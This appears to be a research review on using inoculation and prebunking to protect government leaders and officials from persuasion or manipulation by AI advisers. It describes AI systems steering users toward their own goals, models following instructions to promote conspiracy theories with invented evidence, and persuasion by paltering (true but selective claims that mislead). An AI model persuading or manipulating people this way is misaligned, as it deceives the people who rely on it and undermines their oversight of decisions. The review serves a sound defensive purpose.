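# Inoculation, prebunking and resistance training as defenses against AI persuasion

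## What are inoculation, prebunking and forewarning, and why consider them for powerful decision-makers?

Inoculation, prebunking and forewarning are ways to make people harder to persuade, and all are used before the persuasion attempt. A forewarning tells people that someone is about to try to change their minds. An inoculation adds a weakened version of the coming argument and a rebuttal. Prebunking is the broader term for any such preparation against misleading content. Social psychologists began studying inoculation around 1960, first with ordinary beliefs that hardly anyone attacks, and later with politics, health, advertising and online misinformation. A few researchers now propose using inoculation against the influence of AI systems.

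A minister might use an AI system every working day to summarize long reports, predict how a neighboring government would react to a new tariff, or find the best objections to a draft law. The company that built the system could tune its answers to favor a policy. An intruder, such as a foreign intelligence service, could tamper with the model or the documents it draws on. The system could also steer the minister toward goals of its own, if its training left it with any. In each case, the minister could be influenced without seeing anything that looks like an influence campaign.

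### Leaders who already ask

Some politicians already use chatbots routinely. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he used ChatGPT "quite often" for a second opinion. According to Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, his press secretary responded to criticism by saying that no security-sensitive information went into ChatGPT. That reply addresses what a leader types in, but not how the answers might affect the leader's views. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, describes how South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly shared an answer from Google's Gemini in a political dispute. His office said he used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. Tommy Tuberville, an American senator, consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare.

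The most serious reported case concerns Venezuela. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) relays a TIME magazine account of a December 2025 meeting with Elon Musk at which President Trump spent hours questioning Musk's chatbot, Grok. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said that Grok's answer described Maduro as deeply unpopular and predicted that many would celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. Nothing in the account shows that the answer changed the decision or that anyone had slanted it. Still, a prediction that comes true raises trust in the next one, and Grok's owner was at the meeting. Members of Congress have since questioned the president's reported reliance on a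 privately controlled chatbot and warned that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (Digital Journal, 2026).

High-value decision-makers are people who can, alone or in a small group, start something large and hard to undo. They include heads of government, ministers, senior military and civil officials, and the AI company executives who decide when a new model is ready for release. The term also covers the aides who write their briefings, because a slanted briefing can influence the same decisions.

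Persuading one powerful decision-maker can be worth more than persuading thousands of voters. If a candidate leads an election by 200,000 votes, switching 5,000 voters narrows the lead by 10,000 but doesn't change who wins, whereas changing the mind of the one person deciding on a missile strike changes whether it happens. A persuader can also put far more effort into a single target, for example by fitting every argument to that person's speeches and known sympathies. European policy language already covers both kinds of target. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes a definition of harmful manipulation that includes "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

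Bryson (2026) argues in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that the more important someone's decisions are, the more that person needs a surrounding network that holds their power to account. Psychological training works on the individual, so at best it addresses part of the problem.

### The worry in AI safety

AI safety researchers came to the problem by analogy with image classifiers, which often fail on inputs that someone has searched for to make them fail. Human judgment may similarly fail on arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing. A system could find such arguments while trying to manipulate someone or, more awkwardly, because a user has sincerely asked for the best moral or philosophical case. Attack also looks easier than defense, because a developer can train a system on whether its target ends up agreeing, but nobody has a comparable test for telling manipulation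 from useful information.

One reply is that people can check their intuitions against explicit reasoning and notice when the two disagree. Another is that evolution should have left humans fairly resistant to strangers who try to talk them into things quickly. The second reply is weaker for an assistant that someone has used for months, because such an assistant earns trust on matters the user can check and then keeps it on matters the user can't. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* emphasizes this point. It argues that users will usually benefit from believing the system and that their main difficulty will be noticing the slanted parts of what it says at all, unlike a customer dealing with a salesman.

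An adviser can also do harm without changing anyone's mind. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A treatment that strengthens existing beliefs would not help such a leader and might make things worse.

### Where inoculation came from

Inoculation research grew out of a scare that followed the Korean War. Fewer than two dozen American prisoners of war chose to stay with their captors rather than go home, and many Americans concluded that the captors had "brainwashed" them. Most persuasion research at the time studied how to make messages more effective, but the social psychologist William McGuire looked for ways to help people resist them. He started from earlier studies that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which state the opposing case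 and then rebut it.

McGuire's 1961 theory borrows from vaccination. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ, strong enough to provoke antibodies but too weak to overwhelm it. Similarly, people who encounter a weak version of an opposing argument, and see what is wrong with it, should cope better with the full-strength version later. McGuire's first experiments used truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, because a belief that nobody has ever questioned is like a body that has never been exposed to a germ.

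The analogy fails in one way that matters a good deal for leaders. An opposing argument, unlike a virus, may be correct, so leaders have to consider its merits.

### The parts of a treatment

An inoculation has two parts. The first, which psychologists call threat, is the recipient's realization that a belief is open to attack and might not survive, which motivates them to defend it. A forewarning usually produces threat, though encountering the counterarguments can also do so. The second part, refutational preemption, states opposing arguments and answers them in advance, which gives the recipient material for a defense and some practice. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), describes the pattern as a warning that people may try to manipulate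 you by saying X, followed by an explanation that X is untrue because of Y.

A forewarning alone gives people only the motive to resist. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, define it as advance disclosure of a message's persuasive intent, its content, or both. They report that it works better when more time passes before the message, because people use the gap to counterargue, producing objections silently or aloud. The protection therefore depends on what objections a person can come up with, and a minister warned of a message on a subject outside their competence may not come up with many.

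In a passive inoculation, people read or watch a ready-made rebuttal, while in an active one they produce counterarguments themselves, often in a game or quiz. Inoculations also differ in what they prepare people for. An issue-based inoculation counters a particular claim, such as that a neighboring government is bluffing about its response to a tariff. A technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize tactics that recur across many claims, such as false dilemmas or appeals to fear.

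Both issue-based and technique-based training have drawbacks for someone who handles dozens of subjects a month. Issue-based training requires someone to foresee the argument. Technique-based training applies across subjects, but it helps only if the persuader uses one of the tactics it covers, and an AI system that presents accurate, well-chosen evidence for one side may use none of them.

Some related methods do not address the arguments themselves. One kind of training proves to people that they can be fooled, to shake their illusion of invulnerability, the belief that persuasion works on others but not on oneself. Security services give defensive briefings to warn people they believe are targets or likely targets. These briefings may cover elicitation, which is drawing information out of someone through apparently ordinary conversation. Both methods aim partly to improve persuasion knowledge,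 a person's beliefs about persuaders' motives and tactics and about how to cope with them. Whatever the method, trainers can later give a shortened version, called a booster, to restore protection that has faded.

People who resist persuasion do not always argue against it. Fransen and colleagues describe other strategies, such as avoiding the message, dismissing its source, giving less weight to inconvenient facts, and thinking of other people who agree with them. Dismissing the source takes little effort because it requires attention to only one cue. But it works equally well against good and bad arguments, so it is a questionable habit to encourage in someone who depends on advice.

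### How an experiment measures resistance

In the standard experiment, researchers measure participants' attitudes on an issue and randomly assign them to a control group or a treatment group, which receives the inoculation. After a delay of minutes or weeks, both groups receive the attack message, a persuasive text that argues against their original view. The researchers then measure attitudes again. If the treatment group has kept more of its original view than the control group, the treatment has produced resistance. A fuller design adds a third group that receives neither treatment nor attack, so that researchers can measure how much the attack changes attitudes by itself.

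The usual yardstick for the result is the effect size d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation being a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). Suppose that people rate their support for a treaty from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. People who see no attack average 80. After the attack, untreated people average 64 and inoculated people 70. Then

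d = (70 − 64) / 20 = 0.3.

The attack lowered the untreated group's score by 16 points, and inoculation prevented 6 points of that drop, a little over a third. If a weaker attack brought untreated people down only to 74 and left inoculated people at 80, the effect size would again be 0.3, but the protection would be complete. Interpreting d therefore requires knowing how strong the attack was.

An effect size such as d = 0.3 describes a difference between groups. If scores follow a bell curve, it means that a randomly chosen inoculated person holds the original view more strongly than a randomly chosen untreated person about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That gain is useful across a million voters, but it only modestly improves the odds that one head of government will resist persuasion on one decision.

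In many newer prebunking studies, participants see no attack message and instead judge a mix of accurate and misleading items. Training can improve their ability to tell the two apart, called discrimination, or shift their general tendency to accept or reject items, which psychologists call response bias. Suppose that before training people accept 80 of 100 true items and 40 of 100 false ones. If they accept 80 true and 20 false items afterwards, their discrimination has improved. If they accept 60 true and 20 false, they have halved their errors on the false items only by becoming more suspicious of everything. A study that tested only false items would show the same improvement in both cases.

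### Reasons and manipulation

The attack-message experiment counts any retained belief as a success, even one that should have changed, so it is an inadequate test for decision-makers. Persuasion by reasons offers relevant evidence or argument that the listener can inspect. Manipulation gets agreement by misdirecting or bypassing that inspection, for instance through false urgency or fabricated sources. A change of mind is warranted when the evidence or argument justifies it, whether the source is a hostile government's chatbot or a loyal aide.

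*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that people or AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative strategies, and that there may be no clear line between the two, as when a persuader selects facts to support a case. For example, van der Linden and colleagues discuss a newspaper headline reporting that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the authorities were investigating. The headline was technically not false, but its wording led readers to infer that the vaccine had caused the death, for which there was no evidence at the time. It was the story Facebook users shared most between January and March 2021. An AI-written briefing that lists six sound findings in favor of a tariff and omits four against it would likewise pass a line-by-line fact-check.

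Inoculation is also hard to apply to AI advice because the classical method protects an attitude that someone already holds, and a minister often consults the system precisely because they have no settled view yet. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes instead protecting the ability to decide, for each answer an AI system gives, whether to accept it, verify it or take the matter to a human expert. Komissarov would teach this through guided exposure to the systems' failures, on the theory that people learn more from being misled by a confidently stated error than from hearing that errors occur. The proposal rests on informal classroom observations, and Komissarov describes it as empirically untested.

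## What does an AI persuader do that earlier persuaders could not?

A chatbot writes a new message after every reply, so it can respond to a reader's objections. The attack message in a standard inoculation experiment is a fixed text. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o shifted British adults' political views 41 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 percent.

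Conversation alone makes prepared refutations harder to rely on. Suppose a minister has learned a rebuttal to the claim that a neighboring government is bluffing about a tariff. When the minister types it in, the AI answers within a second, and the minister's training didn't cover how to respond to that answer.

### Against expert humans

Skilled people can also answer objections, so a fair test has to compare AI with them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made this comparison in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants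 whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The researchers recruited three groups of strong human opponents. They selected 87 talented amateurs through a tournament among 1,154 online workers. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

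| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected amateurs | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even the best individual human persuaders don't seem to have matched the AI, since none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points rather than 7.0.

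The fourth experiment measured behavior, using small amounts of real money. Participants talked either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

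Coaching did little to make the human debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions in which they could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

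The coached debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI's lead fell to 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). A government could set similar limits on its own assistants, but they would then be much less useful for summarizing long reports.

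### More claims than anyone can prepare for

The slowed-down models made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the unrestricted ones made about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

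This doesn't quite prove that the claims cause the persuasion, because the restriction changed speed, length and number of claims together. But the *Levers* experiments support the same explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

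It is still unclear why a larger number of claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little persuasion, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The explanation matters for defense because teaching people to distrust sheer quantity would not help someone who has just read the one argument that convinces them.

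This volume of claims weakens refutational preemption most. A training session can answer a handful of opposing arguments, but 37 claims over a median of six exchanges is about six new claims per reply. Counterarguing also becomes harder. Six replies of 294 words take more than seven minutes to read at an ordinary pace of 240 words a minute, which is half of a 14-minute conversation, and the reader must also type their own messages. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate claims and object to them.

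### Misleading people without a recognizable trick

The most effective strategy in the *Levers* experiments was supplying relevant evidence. Honest advisers do this too, so technique-based training has little to teach people to watch for. A warning list that included it would flag most good briefings. Personalization, a common worry since the Cambridge Analytica scandal over targeted political advertising, added only 0.43 points on average.

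An automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of the claims in the *Levers* conversations as accurate, so inaccuracy may not give a manipulative system away. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For instance, when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors look more like a byproduct of the persuasion than its cause, since explicitly telling one model to fabricate information increased its false claims without making it significantly more persuasive.

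Participants hardly noticed the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and how much participants felt the partner had lied or made things up.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether truth has an advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when promoting the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when debunking it. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference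 in size between the promoting and debunking effects was not statistically significant for either version, even though fact-checking in the first three experiments classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

In the first experiment, debunking did produce more of the largest changes of mind, moving 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent for promotion. But the participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger and said they learned more new information, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Someone misled this way has no bad experience to learn from and may well go back to the same system with the next question.

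The researchers then told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed at 11.0. In about 15 percent of the promotion conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and those conversations reduced belief. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of the standard model's effect, although very few of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The one-sided tariff briefing described earlier is another example. Trainers could include paltering in a list of tactics, but readers can't recognize it in a particular briefing unless they know what is missing.

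A model's built-in safeguards, if it has any, can therefore do more than the listener can to prevent harmful persuasion. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to promote conspiracies and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. If an intruder has altered a minister's system, the minister can't assume that such safeguards still work.

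Correcting participants afterward was surprisingly effective. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy learned that the AI might have given them false information, then talked with a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Conditions were close to ideal, however, because the correction came immediately, from a model that had the whole transcript and the persuader's hidden instructions. In a ministry, someone would first have to suspect the conversation and have a record of it, and if the claims were true but selective, there would be fewer falsehoods to rebut.

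People were also more careful about what they would say in public. Promotion had little effect on the social media posts they wrote and said they would share, whereas debunking changed the posts a lot. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because spreading falsehoods can damage a person's reputation. An official who has to defend a view in front of colleagues might show some of the same caution, though the experiment did not test that.

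### Less arguing back

Inoculation gives even well-prepared people little protection if they don't use it to object. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with S. Jung, in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies and tried to move people away from their initial view, but some people thought their partner was another participant and others thought it was an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position and changed their minds more.

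Many participants in pilot studies described an AI's position as fixed, or said it could not really hold an opinion. Tomaino argues that people therefore see little point in trying to persuade an AI. When they don't argue, they also miss the chance to strengthen their own view by finding reasons for it. The AI's persuasive advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and again when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. If that holds for more serious subjects than exercise, a trainer could get officials to argue more just by telling them to try to persuade the AI.

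Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports on four related studies by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which everyone read the same message against their own position on a policy. Readers who thought an AI had written it were more receptive, and more willing to share the arguments and look for others like them. They regarded AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. This last belief is a particular problem for inoculation, because it may weaken the sense of threat that inoculation relies on. However, the studies mainly measured openness rather than whether people changed their minds. When Tomaino and Jung used a message that participants could not answer, the AI label no longer made it more persuasive.

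Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had believers in a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debate it with a chatbot labeled as either an AI or a human. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points under the AI label and by about 13 under the human label, and the researchers detected no difference in counterarguing. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. The analysis excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked with a human, though their initial beliefs were similar to those of the remaining participants. An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, on conspiracy theories in general, had found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have grown warier of chatbots, especially on health. A leader's decisions probably resemble a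 personally important health question more than a chat about exercise, so reduced counterarguing with AI is a risk to check for, not an established effect. Warnings may also partly counteract it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 percent.

An AI persuader is hard to argue with because it never runs out of answers. An MIT Sloan article describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants tried to check a language model's suggestions for a business case by challenging them. The more they challenged the model, the more strongly it defended its original answer. Each objection lets the model add more claims, and the number of claims seems to be what persuades people. The article recommends checking the output outside the chat.

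### Getting and keeping a leader's attention

The experiments paid people to sit through a conversation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that holding someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and that this will limit AI's influence. This is a good argument about voters, who can close the chat window, but a much weaker one about a minister whose work requires opening an assistant every morning.

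Persuasion by AI also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision. This decay would be a problem for an election campaign, but it matters less when the person being persuaded is a head of government, who may act on a conversation the same afternoon and can consult the system again before the next decision.

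## How does inoculation protect a commitment someone already holds?

A minister with no view yet on a new tariff will still have settled commitments, such as the belief that courts should be independent or that a human should approve certain military decisions. Researchers designed classical inoculation to protect beliefs like these.

### The first experiment and its replication

In a 1961 paper, McGuire explained why he expected cultural truisms, the unquestioned beliefs in his first experiments, to be fragile. People tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs, so they stay confident but get no practice in defending them. When they face a strong objection that they can't avoid, they have little to say.

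McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis compared two ways of preparing people to resist an attack on a belief. A supportive defense gives reasons for the belief and mentions no objections. A refutational defense states some objections and answers them, which later researchers call refutational preemption. A few days later, participants read a strong attack on the belief. Those who had read the refutational defense changed their minds less than those who had read the supportive one or nothing. McGuire thought that people who had never doubted a belief saw little point in studying more reasons for it.

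The two men reported few statistics by today's standards, and nobody repeated their experiment directly for six decades. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 679 Dutch university students and two truisms, one about the benefits of antibiotics and one about the importance of investing in education. Participants read essays of 700 to 800 words and rated their belief on a 15-point scale. Two to seven days later they read an attack of about the same length and rated their belief again.

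Averaged over the two topics, belief fell by 2.22 points among untreated people, 2.40 among those who had read supportive essays and 1.40 among those who had read the inoculation. The supportive essays therefore prevented none of the drop, while inoculation prevented 37 percent of it, an effect size of about d = 0.4.

The protection was weaker than these figures suggest. Participants gave their first rating after the treatment, and on education the inoculated group already started lower. Its average rating fell from 13.26 to 11.52, while the untreated group's fell from 13.87 to 10.83. The inoculated group's drop was 1.30 points smaller, but its final rating was only 0.69 points higher. Reading objections, even refuted ones, may have lowered the inoculated group's confidence before the first rating. The researchers also excluded 188 people who rated either belief below 10 after the treatment,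 which would make inoculation look more effective than it was if the essay had pushed some of them that low. On antibiotics, the two groups' changes did not differ significantly.

### Arguments the training did not cover

Trainers can't foresee every objection, so inoculation is much more useful if refuting a few arguments also protects against others. Papageorgis and McGuire tested this in a follow-up experiment and found some protection against new arguments, though less than against the arguments they had refuted.

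The next experiment had less encouraging results. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, recruited 168 students at the University of Illinois and told them he was developing a test for selecting senior government staff. They read 600-word essays on four health truisms and underlined the key clause in each paragraph, which helped hide the study's purpose. One truism was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. A supportive essay explained that checkups catch illnesses early and reduce epidemics. A refutational essay mentioned the objections that yearly checkups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization, then rebutted both. The attack that followed either developed those two objections at full strength or raised two different ones, such as the claim that checkups encourage hypochondria.

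Belief averaged 12.44 out of 15 among people who read neither a defense nor an attack. The table gives the averages for people who read an attack, with or without a defense beforehand.

| Defense before the attack | Belief after an attack using the refuted arguments | Belief after an attack using new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | not applicable | 10.54 |
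| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutational, then supportive | 11.35 | 11.19 |

Among people who had read no defense, an attack lowered belief by 2.50 points. Refutation alone prevented almost 90 percent of that loss when the attack reused the refuted arguments, but almost none when the arguments were new. When the attack used new arguments, the belief of people who had read both kinds of defense fell about half as much as that of people who had read none.

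McGuire proposed that refuting an objection makes it less believable and also shows people that their belief is open to attack, so they start looking for reasons to hold it. A supportive essay gives them those reasons immediately. Without one, they have to find their own, which takes time if they have never defended the belief before. The experiments that found protection against new arguments left two days or a week between the defense and the attack, but here the attack came in the same session. A trainer who has only the morning before a meeting to prepare an official should therefore provide reasons for the commitment as well as answers to objections.

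### Does threat explain the effect?

In inoculation theory, as the communication researcher Josh Compton describes it, threat motivates people to resist and refutational preemption gives them the resources to do so. If the theory is right, people who feel more threatened by the treatment should resist the attack better.

John Banas and Stephen Rains checked this in a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than untreated people (effect size d = 0.43) and better than people who had received supportive messages (d = 0.22). This means that a randomly chosen inoculated person would hold the original view more strongly than a randomly chosen untreated person about 62 percent of the time, and more strongly than someone who had read a supportive message about 56 percent of the time. As Fransen and colleagues point out, only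 about half of the studies included a supportive message for comparison, and the analysis left out all of McGuire's own experiments because he had reported too few statistics. Later meta-analyses have mostly pooled studies of how well people judge misinformation, not how well they keep a belief under attack.

Banas and Rains did not find that resistance increased with threat. Threat may still matter, since nearly every inoculation contains some and the studies may not have differed enough to reveal its effect. People may also be poor at reporting how threatened they feel. Another possibility is that the refutations produce most of the resistance. Either way, a trainer has little reason to think that a more alarming warning would protect a minister better.

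The evidence for counterarguing is somewhat better. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) found that people who had prepared a defense produced more counterarguments against a later attack, and that people who produced more counterarguments were less affected by it. The second finding is only a correlation, so people who resisted the attack for some other reason might also have listed more objections.

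The meta-analysis gave a more favorable result for new arguments than McGuire's last experiment did. Treatments that refuted different arguments from the ones in the attack worked as well, on average, as treatments that refuted the same ones. Delay may explain part of the difference, since McGuire expected protection against new arguments to need time. The meta-analysis's result is probably the most useful finding for anyone who has to prepare a leader, because it means a short list of refutations can help against a longer list of arguments.

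An AI persuader is a harder test because it can read the minister's rebuttal and switch to an argument it doesn't address. The average protection against new arguments may overstate the protection against one the persuader chose because the listener seems to have no answer to it.

### Disputed beliefs and people already persuaded

Most political commitments are controversial, unlike the truisms McGuire studied, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth. He warned that his results might not carry over to controversial beliefs, because people who hold one already know that others reject it. They don't need to read a refuted objection before they take a supportive essay seriously, so he expected supportive defenses to work better for them than for holders of truisms. He also thought that they might avoid refutational defenses, which would remind them how strong the other side's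 case is.

Later experiments supported only part of this. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, tested several defenses on a controversial marketing issue. All of them, including the supportive defense, produced resistance, but the refutational defense worked better. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, tested inoculation on a disputed belief by having people defend it in a group, and their results also favored inoculation. The 2010 meta-analysis, which included many contested topics, also found that inoculation worked better than supportive messages.

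Truisms can become disputed beliefs. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original truisms on Dutch students, none reached the average of 13 on a 15-point scale that the researchers required for a truism. The commitment to human approval of military decisions could also become disputed. A minister who took office when everybody agreed with it might have to defend it a few years later against colleagues who consider it old-fashioned. The minister would then want both good reasons for it and a fair account of the objections.

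Inoculation is also less straightforward when the audience already holds the opposing view. Researchers call this therapeutic inoculation, by analogy with vaccines given after an infection. In a 2007 experiment on agricultural biotechnology, Wood gave the same inoculation to supporters, opponents and people with no firm view, and it increased resistance to a later attack in all three groups. But if an opponent ends up more favorable to biotechnology, the treatment has changed that person's belief rather than protected it, and perhaps made the new view more durable.

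McGuire's 1961 experiment tests treatment after persuasion more cleanly, because half of the conditions that combined an attack with a defense put the defense second. Reading the defense afterward worked about as well as reading it beforehand. Belief averaged 11.93 among people who read both supportive and refutational essays after an attack and 11.40 among those who read them first, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, belief stayed at 9.62 when the refutations answered arguments the attack hadn't used and people received no supporting reasons. Someone trying to undo an AI system's influence on a minister would therefore want to know which arguments the minister had heard. A saved transcript would help, as it did when Costello and colleagues used a second AI to correct what the first had told people about conspiracy theories.

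### Values that people hold without reasons

Arguments about policy usually come down to values such as freedom, equality or security. Maio (2002), in *Values*, gives the example of abortion, which one person opposes because of the sanctity of life and another defends because of freedom. People feel strongly about such values and often treat them as needing no further explanation. If people have rarely had to explain their values, they may be as poorly prepared to defend them as they are to defend McGuire's truisms.

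Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested this without attacking anyone's values. In their first experiment, they asked people to analyze their reasons for holding particular values, and this changed how people rated those values. If people had already had good reasons in mind, going over them should have made little difference. A second experiment supported the explanation that people lacked such reasons, because the ratings changed only when the researchers had not supplied any. In a third, the effect appeared among people with a range of personal characteristics.

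This allows a kind of persuasion that refutational preemption doesn't cover. An AI system could ask a minister why accountability matters, then ask why again after hearing the answer. It would make no claims to fact-check and offer no counterarguments that the minister could have prepared for. The questions could also be sincere, and a good human adviser might ask them too. The experiments show that such questioning can change how people rate values, but not that people abandon the values or act differently afterwards.

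Bernard and colleagues then had participants read a message against the value of equality. In the first experiment, some participants wrote their own defense beforehand, either giving reasons for equality or refuting arguments against it. Both groups were less persuaded than people who had prepared nothing. McGuire's supportive essays had given hardly any protection, perhaps because his participants read someone else's reasons for a belief they already took for granted, and so did not find out how many reasons of their own they had.

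The second experiment compared writing refutations with reading them. Each helped, and people who did both resisted the attack most. Protection also extended beyond the value itself: people who argued back more kept more favorable attitudes on matters related to equality. An official preparing for a difficult conversation might therefore spend half an hour writing down why a commitment matters and what is wrong with the objections before reading a list the staff have prepared. Reading the list first would make it harder to tell which reasons were the official's own.

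### A minister and a fourth argument

Suppose a defense minister has promised that an officer will approve every cyberattack on a foreign network before the ministry's AI system launches it. Other governments have dropped this requirement, and the minister expects pressure to do the same. The minister's staff collect the three strongest arguments against requiring approval and write an answer to each.

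| Argument against approval | Prepared refutation |
|---|---|
| An attack on our networks does its damage in seconds, and approval takes 20 minutes. | The system can disconnect our own networks at once without approval. Only the strike on a foreign network has to wait, and few strikes lose their value in 20 minutes. |
| In exercises, the system identified the attacker correctly more often than officers did. | Exercises contain only the tricks that their designers thought of. A real attacker may plant evidence against another country, and an officer who knows the political situation may notice that the accusation makes no sense. |
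| Officers approve 98 of every 100 recommendations, so their approval changes nothing. | The two refusals may have prevented a war. The ministry can slip faulty recommendations into the queue to test whether officers catch them, and give officers more time if they don't. |

The staff warn the minister that even a well-informed person might find these arguments hard to answer. The minister also writes down the reasons for requiring approval. The most important is that someone should be accountable for an attack on another country, and another is that an officer can notice circumstances nobody planned for.

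If the ministry's AI assistant brings up the 20-minute delay, the minister has an answer. McGuire's figures suggest that refutation protects best in this case. But the assistant might reply that an attacker can move to other machines within 20 minutes. The refutation has to hold up against that reply, so a trainer shouldn't choose weak versions of the objections just because they are easy to rebut.

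The assistant then offers a fourth argument, that approval makes people less accountable. When a strike goes wrong, the officer will blame the system's recommendation and the minister will blame the officer. If the minister signed precise launch rules in advance and let the system apply them, everyone would know who was responsible.

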